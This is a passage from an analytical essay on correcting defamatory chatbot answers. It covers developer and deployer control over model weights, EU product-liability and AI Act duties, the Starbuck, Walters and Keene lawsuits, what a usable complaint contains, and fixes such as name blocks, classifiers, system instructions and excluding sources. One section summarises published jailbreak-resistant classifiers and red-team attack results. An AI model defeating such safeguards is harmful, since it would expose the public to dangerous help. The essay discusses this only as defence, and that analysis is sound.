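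The developer can also close the deployer's account, and the deployer can switch to another model or stop its product from answering questions about named people. These measures are cruder because, like Cox disconnecting a household, they end lawful uses along with the unlawful one. Still, a deployer's lack of access to the weights does not prove that it could do nothing.

A company that runs downloaded weights has every power in the table over its own copy, although it may have no staff who know how to alter weights safely. Many companies instead pay a computing firm to run a published model for them. The computing firm then controls that copy of the weights, and the situation is again much like the one in the middle column, except that the developer is no longer involved.

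### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer can move from the first column to the third in a day. When the Chinese company Moonshot launched its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, people could use it only through Moonshot, which promised to release the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot released them on 4 November (Raschka, 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*). Until then, it could have corrected the model for everyone. Since then, it has been able to correct the copy it runs and publish a new version, but it can't make anyone else install that version.

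A developer can still correct a model before release, and every copy then starts with those corrections. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that, before releasing the weights, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write programs that exploit software flaws. However, anyone who downloads the weights can train them further and may undo such a change. Correction before release also works better for general dangers than for false statements about individuals, who can hardly complain about a model before anyone has used it.

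The loss of control matters more because downloadable models are now close behind closed ones. If they were much worse, few companies would build products on them. Raschka measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on an index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its own index.

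Other measures give a wider gap. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and estimates a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. None of these figures measures how often a model invents criminal convictions. But they do suggest that published weights now matter to companies as well as hobbyists, because a company can build a commercial product on a downloaded model without losing much capability.

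### Control under the Product Liability Directive

EU legislators have had to decide when a manufacturer still controls software that it has already sold. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It covers products that enter the EU market from 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive still governs older ones. Software counts as a product, and the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, make clear that this includes AI systems used over the internet.

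Under the directive, "manufacturer's control" includes changing the product, adding components to it, or authorising someone else to do so. It also includes having "the ability to supply software updates or upgrades, themselves or via a third party", so a manufacturer that can intervene in this way has control even if it never does.

Under Article 11 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer can normally escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. It loses that defence if the defect is due to "a lack of software updates or upgrades necessary to maintain safety" and the matter was within its control. For example, suppose a company sells a boiler regulated by an AI system. Two years later, the system misreads signals from a new type of thermostat, overheats the boiler and burns down a house. If the company could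 have sent the boiler an update, it cannot defend itself by showing that the system worked when it was sold.

Like the loss of a safe harbour, this removes a protection without creating liability. The owner of the house must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, although the directive makes this easier in some cases. According to the recitals, the directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. The defence would fail anyway for a fault that was in the weights from the start, as the roofer's conviction may have been. Article 11 also provides a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with current scientific knowledge, but not for a defect that the manufacturer knew about and could not repair.

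It is less clear who controls published weights. The developer cannot alter other people's copies, but the definition refers to *supplying* updates, and a developer can usually publish a corrected version. The recitals excuse a manufacturer when supplying or installing an update is beyond its control, for instance because the owner does not install it. So publishing a safety correction may be enough, while a developer that could have published one but did not may lose the defence. This seems sensible, but courts have yet to apply the directive.

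The directive may not cover some developers, because it exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a manufacturer builds such software into a commercial product, the manufacturer, not the original developer, is liable for the software's defects. But Moonshot sells access to the same model whose weights it gives away, so it is debatable whether releasing the weights is non-commercial. It is also debatable whether weights alone qualify, since the recitals describe software with openly shared source code. Lee and colleagues note that many so-called open-source models come without any information about their training data.

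A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control counts as its manufacturer. It can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part it did not affect. A company that replaces a boiler's casing may be able to prove this, but a company that fine-tunes a model will find it hard, because the same weights contribute to answers on many subjects.

None of this is likely to help the roofer. People can claim compensation under the directive for death, personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. The directive does not cover harm to reputation, and its recitals state that pure economic loss, such as the roofer's lost jobs, does not by itself trigger liability. If the accusation caused him a medically recognised psychological illness, he could try to claim for it and the resulting losses.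 Even then, the company could argue that his complaint is about information, which the recitals do not treat as a product. The directive does not affect his rights under other laws, such as libel.

### Duties to correct under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act comes closer to imposing a duty to intervene. Article 20 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 20* page) applies to the provider of a high-risk system, roughly the company that markets it under its own name. If the provider has reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules, it must immediately make the system comply, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, as appropriate, and tell the deployers. A provider that cannot repair a system therefore seems to have no excuse for leaving it in use. This may achieve little once weights have been downloaded, since recalling every copy is no easier than repairing it.

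The duty covers only high-risk systems, such as tools for sorting job applications, so it does not cover a general chatbot's remark about a roofer. It does not apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

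A company that builds a recruitment tool on somebody else's model will have to correct the tool without being able to change the model's weights. The amended Article 25, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the company and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the company needs to comply. If a company turns an existing system into a high-risk one, it takes over as provider, and the original provider must tell it about known limitations and ways the system fails. The original provider does not have this duty if it had clearly ruled out such a change.

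A separate rule decides when someone who modifies a general-purpose model, such as the model behind a chatbot, becomes a provider too. Providers of such models have had duties since 2 August 2025, which the European Commission interprets in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model, and its duties then cover only the modification. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the law firm Freshfields explains, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models that pose systemic risks (the Act's category for the most capable models) and a third of 10^23 for others.

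Very few companies will reach that threshold. Additional training takes about as much computation per token as the original training did. If the developer used 10 trillion tokens, another company would have to train the whole model on more than 3.3 trillion further tokens to become a provider. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens would use about one thirty-thousandth of that computation. The threshold measures how much computation a company used, which has little to do with whether it can correct an answer. A company that used a few hundred examples and accidentally taught a model the false claim that the roofer had been convicted would be far below the threshold, yet it could correct the error more easily than anyone else.

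Another rule in the 2026 amendments depends more explicitly on the ability to correct. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned the marketing of certain AI systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A system not intended for this purpose is exempt if it has reasonable safeguards to prevent such material and to correct observed or reported misuse. In the recitals, the European Union mentions extra measures for providers that keep "effective control" over a system, for instance by offering it through a website. Which corrections are reasonable also depends on how the provider released the system, including as open source. A developer that can no longer change its model may therefore have less to do, whether or not it was right to give up control.

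### The roofer's three companies

Suppose people ask the same model 10,000 questions about the roofer each year through three companies. The developer's own chatbot receives 6,000. A home-repair app that sends its questions to the developer's computers receives 3,000, and a trade directory that runs downloaded weights on its own computers receives 1,000. If 2% of answers are false, the three companies give 120, 60 and 20 false answers a year, which cost the roofer $120,000, $60,000 and $20,000.

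The developer can change the most answers. If it corrects the weights completely and the app moves to the corrected version, 180 of the 200 false answers stop. The other 20 come from the directory, and the developer can only offer it a new version. The app company cannot change the weights, but it can stop its own 60 false answers with an instruction or a filter. If those answers come from an outdated register that the app consults, the developer's correction may not help, and the app company will have to remove the register. The directory has full control over its 20 answers and cannot blame the developer for failing to change a copy that the developer cannot reach.

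The Deanes could end all the harm by taking down one sheet of paper, but none of these companies can stop all the answers alone. It makes sense to ask only which answers each company could have stopped. Both the developer and the app company could have stopped the app's 60 answers, but that need not excuse either of them, since two of the judges in *Byrne v Deane* saw evidence against both of the people who ran the club.

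The roofer probably knows none of this. He may have only a customer's screenshot from the app, which may not show whose model wrote the answer or whose computers the model ran on.

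## What a complaint must say, and who must receive it

The roofer's screenshot would be enough if it showed a page on an ordinary website. He could send the host the page's address, and an employee could read the page and delete it. The statutes are written for complaints of this kind. A copyright notice under section 512 must identify the infringing material and help the host find it, and a host that wants the safe harbour must name an agent to receive such notices. Under the Digital Services Act, a notice should likewise give the exact location of the content, such as its web address.

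A chatbot's answer usually has no such location, and the roofer wants to prevent the next answer, which will probably use different words. One customer may read that he has a fraud conviction, and another that he went to prison for cheating elderly homeowners. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann have made the same point about copyright. A notice to a host concerns a copy that exists, while a notice to a company that runs a model concerns answers the model hasn't generated yet.

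The company therefore has one sample and must decide how much else the complaint covers. The sensible course is to treat it as covering the claim that the roofer was convicted of fraud, however the model words it. The roofer can show that this claim is false, and an employee can check it. A complaint about only the exact sentence would be nearly useless, because the model may never produce that sentence again. If the complaint covered anything damaging about the roofer, the company would have to check every statement about him or stop answering questions about him.

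Even so, it can be hard to tell whether two statements make the same claim. James Keene, an author and former FBI operative, is suing Google in Illinois over its AI Overviews. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegations, which no court has yet tested. In May 2025, overviews stated that he was serving a life sentence, in one version for murdering three women. Keene complained twice that month and again after 27 June, and Google privately apologised for an "unknown error". In June 2026, another overview stated that he had a life sentence. Later ones called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin".

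If this is true, the June 2026 overview repeated something Google had known to be false for a year. The later overviews are harder to judge. Keene denies that he ever sold guns or was a kingpin, but an employee who had looked into the life sentence would not necessarily have learned anything about either claim.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, has a longer history of complaints. According to his pleading in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), he learned in December 2023 that Google's chatbot Bard was describing him as an admirer of the white supremacist Richard Spencer. Bard cited nonexistent articles, videos and books, and also produced arguments for putting Starbuck to death. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagged Google and its chief executive, and asked for a retraction. A Google employee who knew two of Bard's engineers contacted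 him the same day, and he emailed her about the problem.

He posted again on 22 February 2024 and tagged a senior director at Bard, who then followed him on X. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned.

Starbuck's lawyers wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025. They served some of this correspondence on Google's registered agent, who is appointed to receive legal papers for the company, and Google's legal support team confirmed receiving it. The lawsuit concerns 22 answers that Google's AI tools generated between 14 August and 17 October. The answers included claims that several women had accused Starbuck of sexual assault, that he had joined the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and that he had shot a man in the leg. Google has not argued that any of this is true.

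In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Google asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, and Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026. Both sides accepted for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he has to prove actual malice. Because Google is a company, he has to prove that the particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. It therefore mattered what the complaints contained and who had read them.

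Google objected that Starbuck had not said what the two letters contained. He had not attached them, and Adams did not know which false statements, if any, they identified. The judge pointed out that Google had not produced the letters either, and held that, for now, it was enough that they might have identified the statements in the lawsuit.

Google also objected that the letters had gone to its legal department rather than to the engineers responsible for the AI's answers. Adams knew of no binding authority that required Starbuck to notify the engineers directly. Starbuck will eventually have to prove what the engineers knew, but Adams was not convinced that the legal department played no part in policing the answers, because managing such a system is "certainly a team effort".

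Google's third argument was that Starbuck should have pleaded how Google could have fixed the problem. Adams answered in a footnote that Google had cited no case requiring this and that he knew of no binding one. This seems right, because only Google can inspect the system, and a plaintiff has no access to its engineers or documents when he files. The ability to intervene still matters, however. In the sequence of events that Adams thought could show actual malice, the responsible people took no corrective action "even while they could do so", and Google can still try to show that they could not.

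All of this comes from a ruling on the pleadings. In Delaware a claim survives a motion to dismiss if success is reasonably conceivable, which Adams described as a question of possibility rather than probability. The judge declined to disregard the chatbot's statements that it had given false information about Starbuck to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately engineered it against him. Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Activist Robby Starbuck Alleges Massive Defamation by Google AI*, calls such "admissions" red herrings that prove nothing about the facts. He must be right, since Starbuck's own case is that these tools invent things. Starbuck says Bard falsely claimed that Google had apologised to him. An apology from a chatbot therefore doesn't show that anyone at the company has heard the complaint.

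The dates may cause Starbuck more difficulty once there is evidence. Adams thought the letters might have identified "the same 22 representations", but they cannot have, because the second letter was sent two days before the first of the 22 answers. At most, the letters described earlier answers that made the same claims. If they mentioned the Capitol riot, Google knew that story was false before its tools repeated it. If they did not, they may show only that the tools tended to invent things about Starbuck. Google may also say that it had too little time to act, because 15 of the 22 answers came within nine days after the second letter. That would be a weak excuse for the last answer, which came more than two months after that letter.

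### *Walters v. OpenAI*: a company without a warning

Google relied on *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court had decided in OpenAI's favour on 19 May 2025. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), a journalist named Frederick Riehl sent ChatGPT a link to a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights organisation and asked for a summary. ChatGPT first replied that it could not access the internet. After several more attempts, it produced a summary that identified the radio host Mark Walters as the organisation's treasurer and said he was accused of embezzlement. Riehl, who had ties to the organisation and already knew about the lawsuit, established within an hour and a half that the accusation was false.

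The court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had shown neither negligence nor actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. On actual malice, he had no evidence that "anyone at OpenAI had any way of knowing" that the answer would probably be false. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it had released a system it knew would make mistakes. The court replied that this would make developers liable for every mistake, however careful they had been. Walters had never asked OpenAI for a correction or retraction, which Georgia requires before a libel claimant can receive punitive damages.

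Adams distinguished the Georgia case partly because that court had ruled after seeing evidence, and partly because Starbuck says he warned Google before the 22 answers appeared. The warning matters more here, because a developer can know that its model sometimes invents accusations without knowing that a particular accusation is false, and it can learn that from a good complaint.

A complaint would probably not have saved Walters's case. The only known reader had not believed the answer, and nobody showed that ChatGPT had repeated it to anyone else. In his blog post *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, law professor Eric Goldman says the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He also reads the judgment as implying that a developer that tries to prevent hallucinations, or invented statements, cannot have acted with actual malice.

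If the judgment does imply this, it goes too far. A newspaper with excellent fact-checkers still acts with actual malice if its editor prints a story that he knows is false. Likewise, OpenAI's general work on accuracy is good evidence of care when nobody has complained, but weak evidence when an employee has confirmed a complaint and then ignored it.

### Volokh's duty to block

*Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, an instalment of Volokh's draft article on The Volokh Conspiracy, explains how specific notice could lead to liability. Volokh accepts that a company designing a model is very unlikely to know that the model will defame a particular person. But suppose a chatbot invents a federal prosecution of a man, R.R., and makes up quotations from the press about him. R.R. writes to the company that the quotations do not appear in the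 publications named and that no record of the prosecution exists. An employee can check this with a few searches, and then someone at the company knows that the program is producing a libel.

The company could then add the accusation to a list of statements its software must not make, and have an output filter check each answer against the list. If it does not do this fairly promptly, Volokh argues, it lets the program continue while knowing the accusation is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, which is actual malice. He cites *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), in which a newspaper had access to recordings that might have cleared the plaintiff, but nobody there listened to them. The Supreme Court held that "purposeful avoidance of the truth" could amount to actual malice, so a company cannot protect itself by leaving complaints unread.

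Volokh expects the filter to sometimes block harmless statements about R.R. and sometimes miss a reworded accusation. In his view, the company must take reasonable steps to block claims it knows are false, and if it does, it avoids liability for knowing defamation. He also thinks a company that considers filtering impracticable should have to prove it. This fits with Adams's footnote, under which the party that understands the system must also explain its limits.

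According to a review of Volokh's article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, a jury could probably find actual malice if the company could have fixed the problem by altering the model's weights but did nothing. Volokh's version of this condition is better for claimants because it doesn't depend on the weights. A developer might truthfully say that it could not safely remove one accusation from its model, even though it could have blocked that accusation with a filter.

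One objection is that no human at the company wrote the accusation or knew it was about to appear. Volokh answers that booksellers do not write the books they sell, and landowners do not write what strangers post on their walls, yet both can be liable once notified. The analogy is imperfect because a bookseller can read the book before selling another copy, while an AI company cannot read an answer its model has not yet generated. In the roofer's case, an employee who has confirmed the complaint knows only that the next answer about the roofer has a 2% chance of containing the accusation.

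But she also knows that the accusation will be false whenever it appears, and the test for actual malice concerns what a publisher knows about the statement. With 10,000 questions a year, she can be practically certain that it will appear again soon. The objection is stronger if the company has verified nothing, or if the model later makes a different accusation.

### Disputed, false and numerous complaints

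Sometimes the company cannot tell who is right. Volokh would not make it investigate when a model accurately reports an accusation from a credible source and the accused person disputes it. He is concerned with fabrications that a simple search can expose. The roofer's case could fall between these two situations if the model learned the error from a newspaper that confused him with a convicted namesake. A quick search might seem to confirm the claim, because the conviction is real and the article attributes it to him. The employee would have to find out which man the court convicted.

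A roofer who really had defrauded his customers could send almost the same complaint. As *Godfrey* showed, liability after notice encourages a company to remove true statements along with false ones, and this danger is greater with a model. If a host removes a video, the user who uploaded it will usually notice and can object. Section 512 provides a procedure for objecting, and makes people liable for damages if they knowingly misrepresent that material is infringing. A generated answer has no uploader to defend it, and if the company blocks mention of a real conviction, future customers will not know that anything is missing.

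The company therefore needs to verify who is complaining and see some evidence before it blocks a claim permanently. It could block the claim for a few days while it checks, which would limit the harm to an honest complainant without giving a dishonest one a permanent block. But it should not ask for proof that ordinary people cannot get. The roofer can probably get an official certificate that he has no convictions, but he cannot prove that no newspaper has ever reported one.

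The number of complaints is a more practical problem. Volokh compares the company to a reporter, who must look into a subject's denial before publishing, even if such checks take the newspaper's staff a lot of time overall. The comparison slightly understates the company's burden, since a reporter chooses whom to write about, while a chatbot may discuss anybody. Still, basic checks need not take an enormous amount of work. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and receives one complaint a year for every 10,000 of them. If each of the 50,000 complaints takes half an hour, the company needs 25,000 hours of work a year, or about 14 full-time employees. A few difficult disputes could easily cost the company more than all the simple checks together.

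Lawsuits cost far more than checks. In *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh warns that juries may make mistakes about technology, companies may limit what their AI says about real people, and new competitors may be unable to afford lawyers or insurance. His concerns are particularly about liability for negligent design, where a company can't be sure in advance that it has done enough. These concerns are weaker when the duty begins only after the company receives a specific letter, because it can greatly reduce its risk by reading the letter and acting on it.

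### The James Madison Institute's narrower test

The James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025) borrows much from Volokh but gives companies more protection. It argues that section 230 should usually cover language models, and would lift that protection only if five conditions are met. The model must have invented a specific factual accusation with no traceable source. The user must not have asked for or suggested it. The company must have received a notice with the exact prompt and output, and an explanation of why the claim is false and defamatory. The victim must show actual harm. Finally, the company must have failed to act within a reasonable time, given its scale and what is technically feasible.

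The condition about the user is useful because it stops people from asking a chatbot to invent a scandal about themselves and then suing over the result. It also directs attention to the whole conversation. A customer who asks whether a roofer is reliable, for example, has done nothing to encourage a false accusation.

Requiring the exact prompt and output makes sense because they help the company investigate. But limiting the notice to them would be a mistake, since other customers will word their questions differently. The requirement is also easier to meet for people who find the accusation themselves than for people who hear about it from someone else. If a customer tells the roofer that a chatbot called him a fraudster, the roofer may never learn the exact words, although the company may have them in its logs.

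Proving actual harm can be just as difficult. Jotwell points out that a person may know that a chatbot defames him but not who has seen the answers, and so may struggle to prove damage. LTL LED says it can prove damage in its suit against Google over a false AI answer that Minnesota's attorney general had sued the company. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, customers cancelled contracts afterwards, and the company wants more than $100 million. The roofer is less likely to have such evidence, because customers who read that he is a fraudster will probably just call someone else.

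The institute leaves some practical questions open, including how a company should verify who is complaining and whether it must correct the model itself or only the answer. Under the institute's feasibility condition, a court would also have to decide whether the company could have acted. A notice cannot settle that question, but it can prevent the company from arguing that it did not know what to correct.

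### Complaints about an older version

Companies often replace their models, so the version a complaint concerns may no longer exist when a court hears the case. Google argued that Starbuck's posts from 2023 and 2024 were about Bard and could not show what Google knew about Gemini. Judge Adams would not disregard the posts, because Google had combined Bard with Gemini in February 2024 and the two might share a defamatory design, but did not decide whether they were strong evidence.

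The posts and the lawsuit probably concern different AI answers. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) describes the lawsuit as being about Bard, including its claims about Spencer, but none of the 22 answers in the lawsuit concerns Spencer. Both the product and the accusations had changed by 2025. Google may have learned from the posts that its AI invented things about Starbuck, but it could not have learned from them that he did not shoot anyone.

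It would be different if a new model repeated an old accusation. Once a company has confirmed that the roofer has no conviction, this remains true when it releases another model. Before release, it can check whether the new model makes the same mistake by asking it the questions from old complaints. A table like the one Volokh proposes is separate from the model, so the company can also reuse it. A company that keeps such a table but fails to connect it to the new model would find it hard to argue that it had no warning. So notice about one version should count for the next if the accusation is the same, although the company may deserve a short time to test and correct the new model.

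### A complaint the roofer could send

The table shows what a usable complaint might contain. The roofer should not lose his rights for leaving out an item he cannot supply, especially the model version, which many products do not display.

| What to include | Why it helps | What the roofer could send |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The company can repeat the question and see whether the user encouraged the answer | The customer's question and the rest of the conversation |
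| Output | The company can identify the false claim | The screenshot, with a request to block the claim in any wording |
| Date and time | The company can search its logs and work out which version was running | The time at which the customer got the answer |
| Product and model version | The complaint can reach the company that controls the answer | The name of the home-repair app, and the model if the app shows it |
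| Why the claim is false | An employee knows what to check | A statement that he has no convictions and that a newspaper confused him with another man |
| Evidence | The company can reject false complaints | A criminal record certificate, the newspaper's correction and proof of his identity |
| Results of repeated tests | A single test is likely to miss the problem | A note that 3 of 150 new conversations produced the claim |

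The last item is worth the trouble because, if the accusation appears in 2% of answers, an employee would have to ask the question 149 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Software can repeat the question quickly, but somebody has to know that this is necessary.

The roofer also has to get the complaint to the right people. In the Munich case, the publishers' lawyers had to send theirs twice because Google would not deal with it at the first address. A company that offers a complaint form can reasonably ask people to use it, but it should not be able to ignore a clear letter its legal department has received.

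If the roofer writes only to the app company halfway through the year, he warns the company whose app will give 30 of the remaining 100 false answers. The developer's own chatbot will give 60, and the trade directory 10. He should therefore ask the app company whose model it uses and send the developer a copy of his complaint. The developer may not know that the directory runs its model, so the roofer will probably not find out about the directory until one of its users tells him.

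## Quick corrections: filters, instructions, sources and earlier versions

Once an employee confirms the roofer's complaint, the company can act within hours or days without retraining the model. It can block false answers after the model writes them, add an instruction that the model receives with every question, stop the model from consulting a misleading web page, or go back to an earlier version of the model.

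### Blocking a name

The simplest output filter looks for a string, an exact sequence of characters such as a person's name. The software checks each answer against a list of strings and blocks any answer that contains one. Adding a name takes minutes, and the check takes almost no computation.

Around the start of December 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* describes tests in which typing the name anywhere in a conversation produced an error message and ended the chat. Asking ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left had the same result. That question did not contain the name in its usual order, which suggests that the software was checking answers as well as questions.

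A few other names had the same effect, including those of the American law professor Jonathan Turley and Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who took legal action after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had been arrested for bribery. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) recounts that the chatbot invented a sexual harassment claim against him, set on a trip to Alaska that never took place, and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He did not sue, and OpenAI never contacted him, but for more than a year people who asked ChatGPT about him received an error message. The advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2025) still got no answer about him in April 2025.

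The block prevented ChatGPT from repeating the false story, but it also hid everything true about Turley, including his books and columns. He complained that the company had left him the choice of being a "gangster or a ghost".

The block on David Mayer affected more people because many men have that name. One was a theatre historian in Manchester who died in 2023. According to Deccan Herald's *Why wouldn’t ChatGPT say this dead professor’s name?*, a syndicated New York Times report, a Chechen rebel on a terror watch list had used the name as an alias, which caused the professor years of trouble with travel and payments. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to the block. It said that a tool had mistakenly flagged the name for privacy protection, and it quickly fixed the problem. The filter matched only the name, so it blocked true statements about every David Mayer, whichever one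 the tool had in its records.

A block on the roofer's name would stop all 200 false answers a year, along with the 9,800 harmless ones. It would also stop answers about the namesake who was convicted, which that man's customers may need. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* calls such blocks perhaps the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but says they cannot work on a large scale. That seems right, since a company that blocked names in response to 50,000 complaints a year would soon be unable to discuss a large part of the population.

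The company could narrow the filter to answers that contain both the roofer's name and the words "convicted of fraud". The filter would then miss an answer saying that he went to prison for cheating his customers. It would also block the statement that he has never been convicted of fraud, which he would probably want his customers to read.

Filtering by the words of the question has the same weakness. In January 2026 Google stopped showing AI Overviews for certain searches about liver tests. The Guardian had found that the overviews gave normal ranges without allowing for age or sex, so someone with liver disease might think they were healthy. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reports that a search for "lft reference range" (LFT stands for liver function test) still produced an overview. According to Storyboard18, several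 hours after the Guardian pointed this out, none of the reworded searches tested produced one, although Google still offered to answer the same questions in AI Mode.

Google did not accept that the overviews were generally wrong, telling Gizmodo that its clinicians had found much of the information accurate and well supported (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews*, 2026). A company can evidently withdraw an answer before deciding whether it was false, which is useful when a complaint is hard to check.

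### Filters that judge meaning

A more precise filter uses a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. It scores each answer, and the software blocks any that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold stops more false answers but also more true ones. A good classifier can detect that "went to prison for cheating his customers" makes much the same accusation as "was convicted of fraud", and that "has never been convicted" does not.

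Suppose the classifier blocks 95% of the false answers about the roofer and 1% of the true ones. If 200 of 10,000 answers are false, it blocks 190 of them and lets 10 through. It also blocks 98 of the 9,800 true answers, so about a third of the 288 blocked answers are true. The share is this high because true answers outnumber false ones by 49 to 1, so even a low error rate affects many of them.

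The share would be even higher if the falsehood were rarer. If only 20 of the 10,000 answers were false, the same classifier would block 19 of them and about 100 true ones, so 84% of the blocked answers would be true.

How much the wrongly blocked answers matter depends on what the software does next. ChatGPT ended the conversation when someone mentioned David Mayer, but software can instead discard an answer and have the model write another. The last row of the table shows the results with one such retry, if second answers are no more likely to be false than first ones and the classifier is equally accurate on both.

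| Correction | Customers who read the false claim | Customers who get no answer | Roofer's loss from false answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | $200,000 |
| Block on the name | 0 | 10,000 | $0 |
| Classifier | 10 | 288 | $10,000 |
| Classifier with one retry | About 10 | About 8 | About $10,000 |

The assumption is somewhat optimistic, because a question that produced the accusation once may well produce it again. Still, retrying would probably restore most of the true answers, though it would mean generating a few hundred more answers.

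The error rates in this example are invented, but Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has published real ones for classifiers that block help with dangerous weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a version designed to resist universal jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden question. That version increased refusals by 0.38%. Anthropic later reported that the extra refusals were of harmless questions and that the classifiers had increased computing costs by 23.7%.

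The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* screens all traffic with classifiers that use little computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to ones that use more. It refuses 0.05% of real users' traffic and uses a fortieth of the baseline classifier's computation. In more than 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's.

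If a filter stopped 0.05% of the answers about the roofer, it would stop only five a year. But that figure does not show how accurate a libel filter would be. A classifier can recognise instructions for making a nerve agent from the text alone, but a false report of a conviction reads exactly like a true one. To tell them apart, the classifier would need the confirmed facts, perhaps from a table of known falsehoods like the one Volokh proposes. A low refusal rate also does not measure how many false answers get through, since a filter that blocked nothing would have a refusal rate of zero.

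In another respect, libel is easier to filter. Some people try to defeat weapons filters, but most people who look someone up want accurate information, as The Volokh Conspiracy points out, and have no reason to evade a filter.

A company can also use the two-stage design. A simple search for the roofer's name would find the answers that mention him, and the classifier would check only those. If each check cost one cent, checking 10,000 answers would cost $100 a year and prevent $190,000 of loss. The classifier would also check answers about other people with his name, but most of those would pass.

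### Adding an instruction

The company can also change what the model reads before it answers. Telling the model in the system instructions that the roofer has no convictions makes the accusation less likely. This takes effect as soon as the software uses the new instructions, and adds only a few tokens to process per question. The model may still make the accusation, because its weights also influence the answer and may outweigh the instruction.

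OpenAI used an instruction in this way for a much less serious problem. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the company's models had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company traced the habit to the training of an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had unintentionally rewarded creature metaphors. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin", and the habit had also spread to answers that didn't use the personality.

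OpenAI removed the reward and filtered its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The company therefore added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, not to mention goblins. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* notes that the instruction also banned mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI then published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for users who wanted the creatures back. Removing the instruction could bring them back because it had not changed the model itself.

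The company can add an instruction about one roofer, but a long list of such instructions would be impractical. If it put 50,000 corrections of 30 tokens each in front of every question, the model would have to process 1.5 million tokens before answering. The software would need to supply only the relevant correction when a name comes up. The company should also test the wording, because a model given the instruction that a roofer has no fraud conviction may mention this to customers who only asked for his opening hours.

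### Removing a source

If the chatbot looks up web pages, the false answer may come from one of them. The company can exclude that page or rank it so low that the software rarely passes it to the model. This is quick and cheap, and it works well when the page contains the error, as the newspaper article about the roofer does.

Often the source page is accurate and the model has misread it. In the Munich case, the first source cited was a law firm's warning about another business. Excluding it might have stopped the false claim about the publishers, but would also have hidden a useful warning from people dealing with that business.

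Sometimes the cited page has little to do with the false claim. Bot Mutiny reports Keene's allegation that an overview cited Wikipedia for his supposed life sentence, although the Wikipedia article contained no such statement. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study that found AI Overviews regularly stated facts that their cited sources did not support. If the claim comes from the model's weights, removing the cited page removes only the citation.

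It can be hard to tell which page the accusation came from. Testers at NHS Knowledge and Library Services found that repeating a question could change the references, and that some cited sources seemed to contribute little to the summary. The company should therefore repeat its questions many times before and after excluding the page, and compare how often the accusation appears.

### Returning to an earlier version

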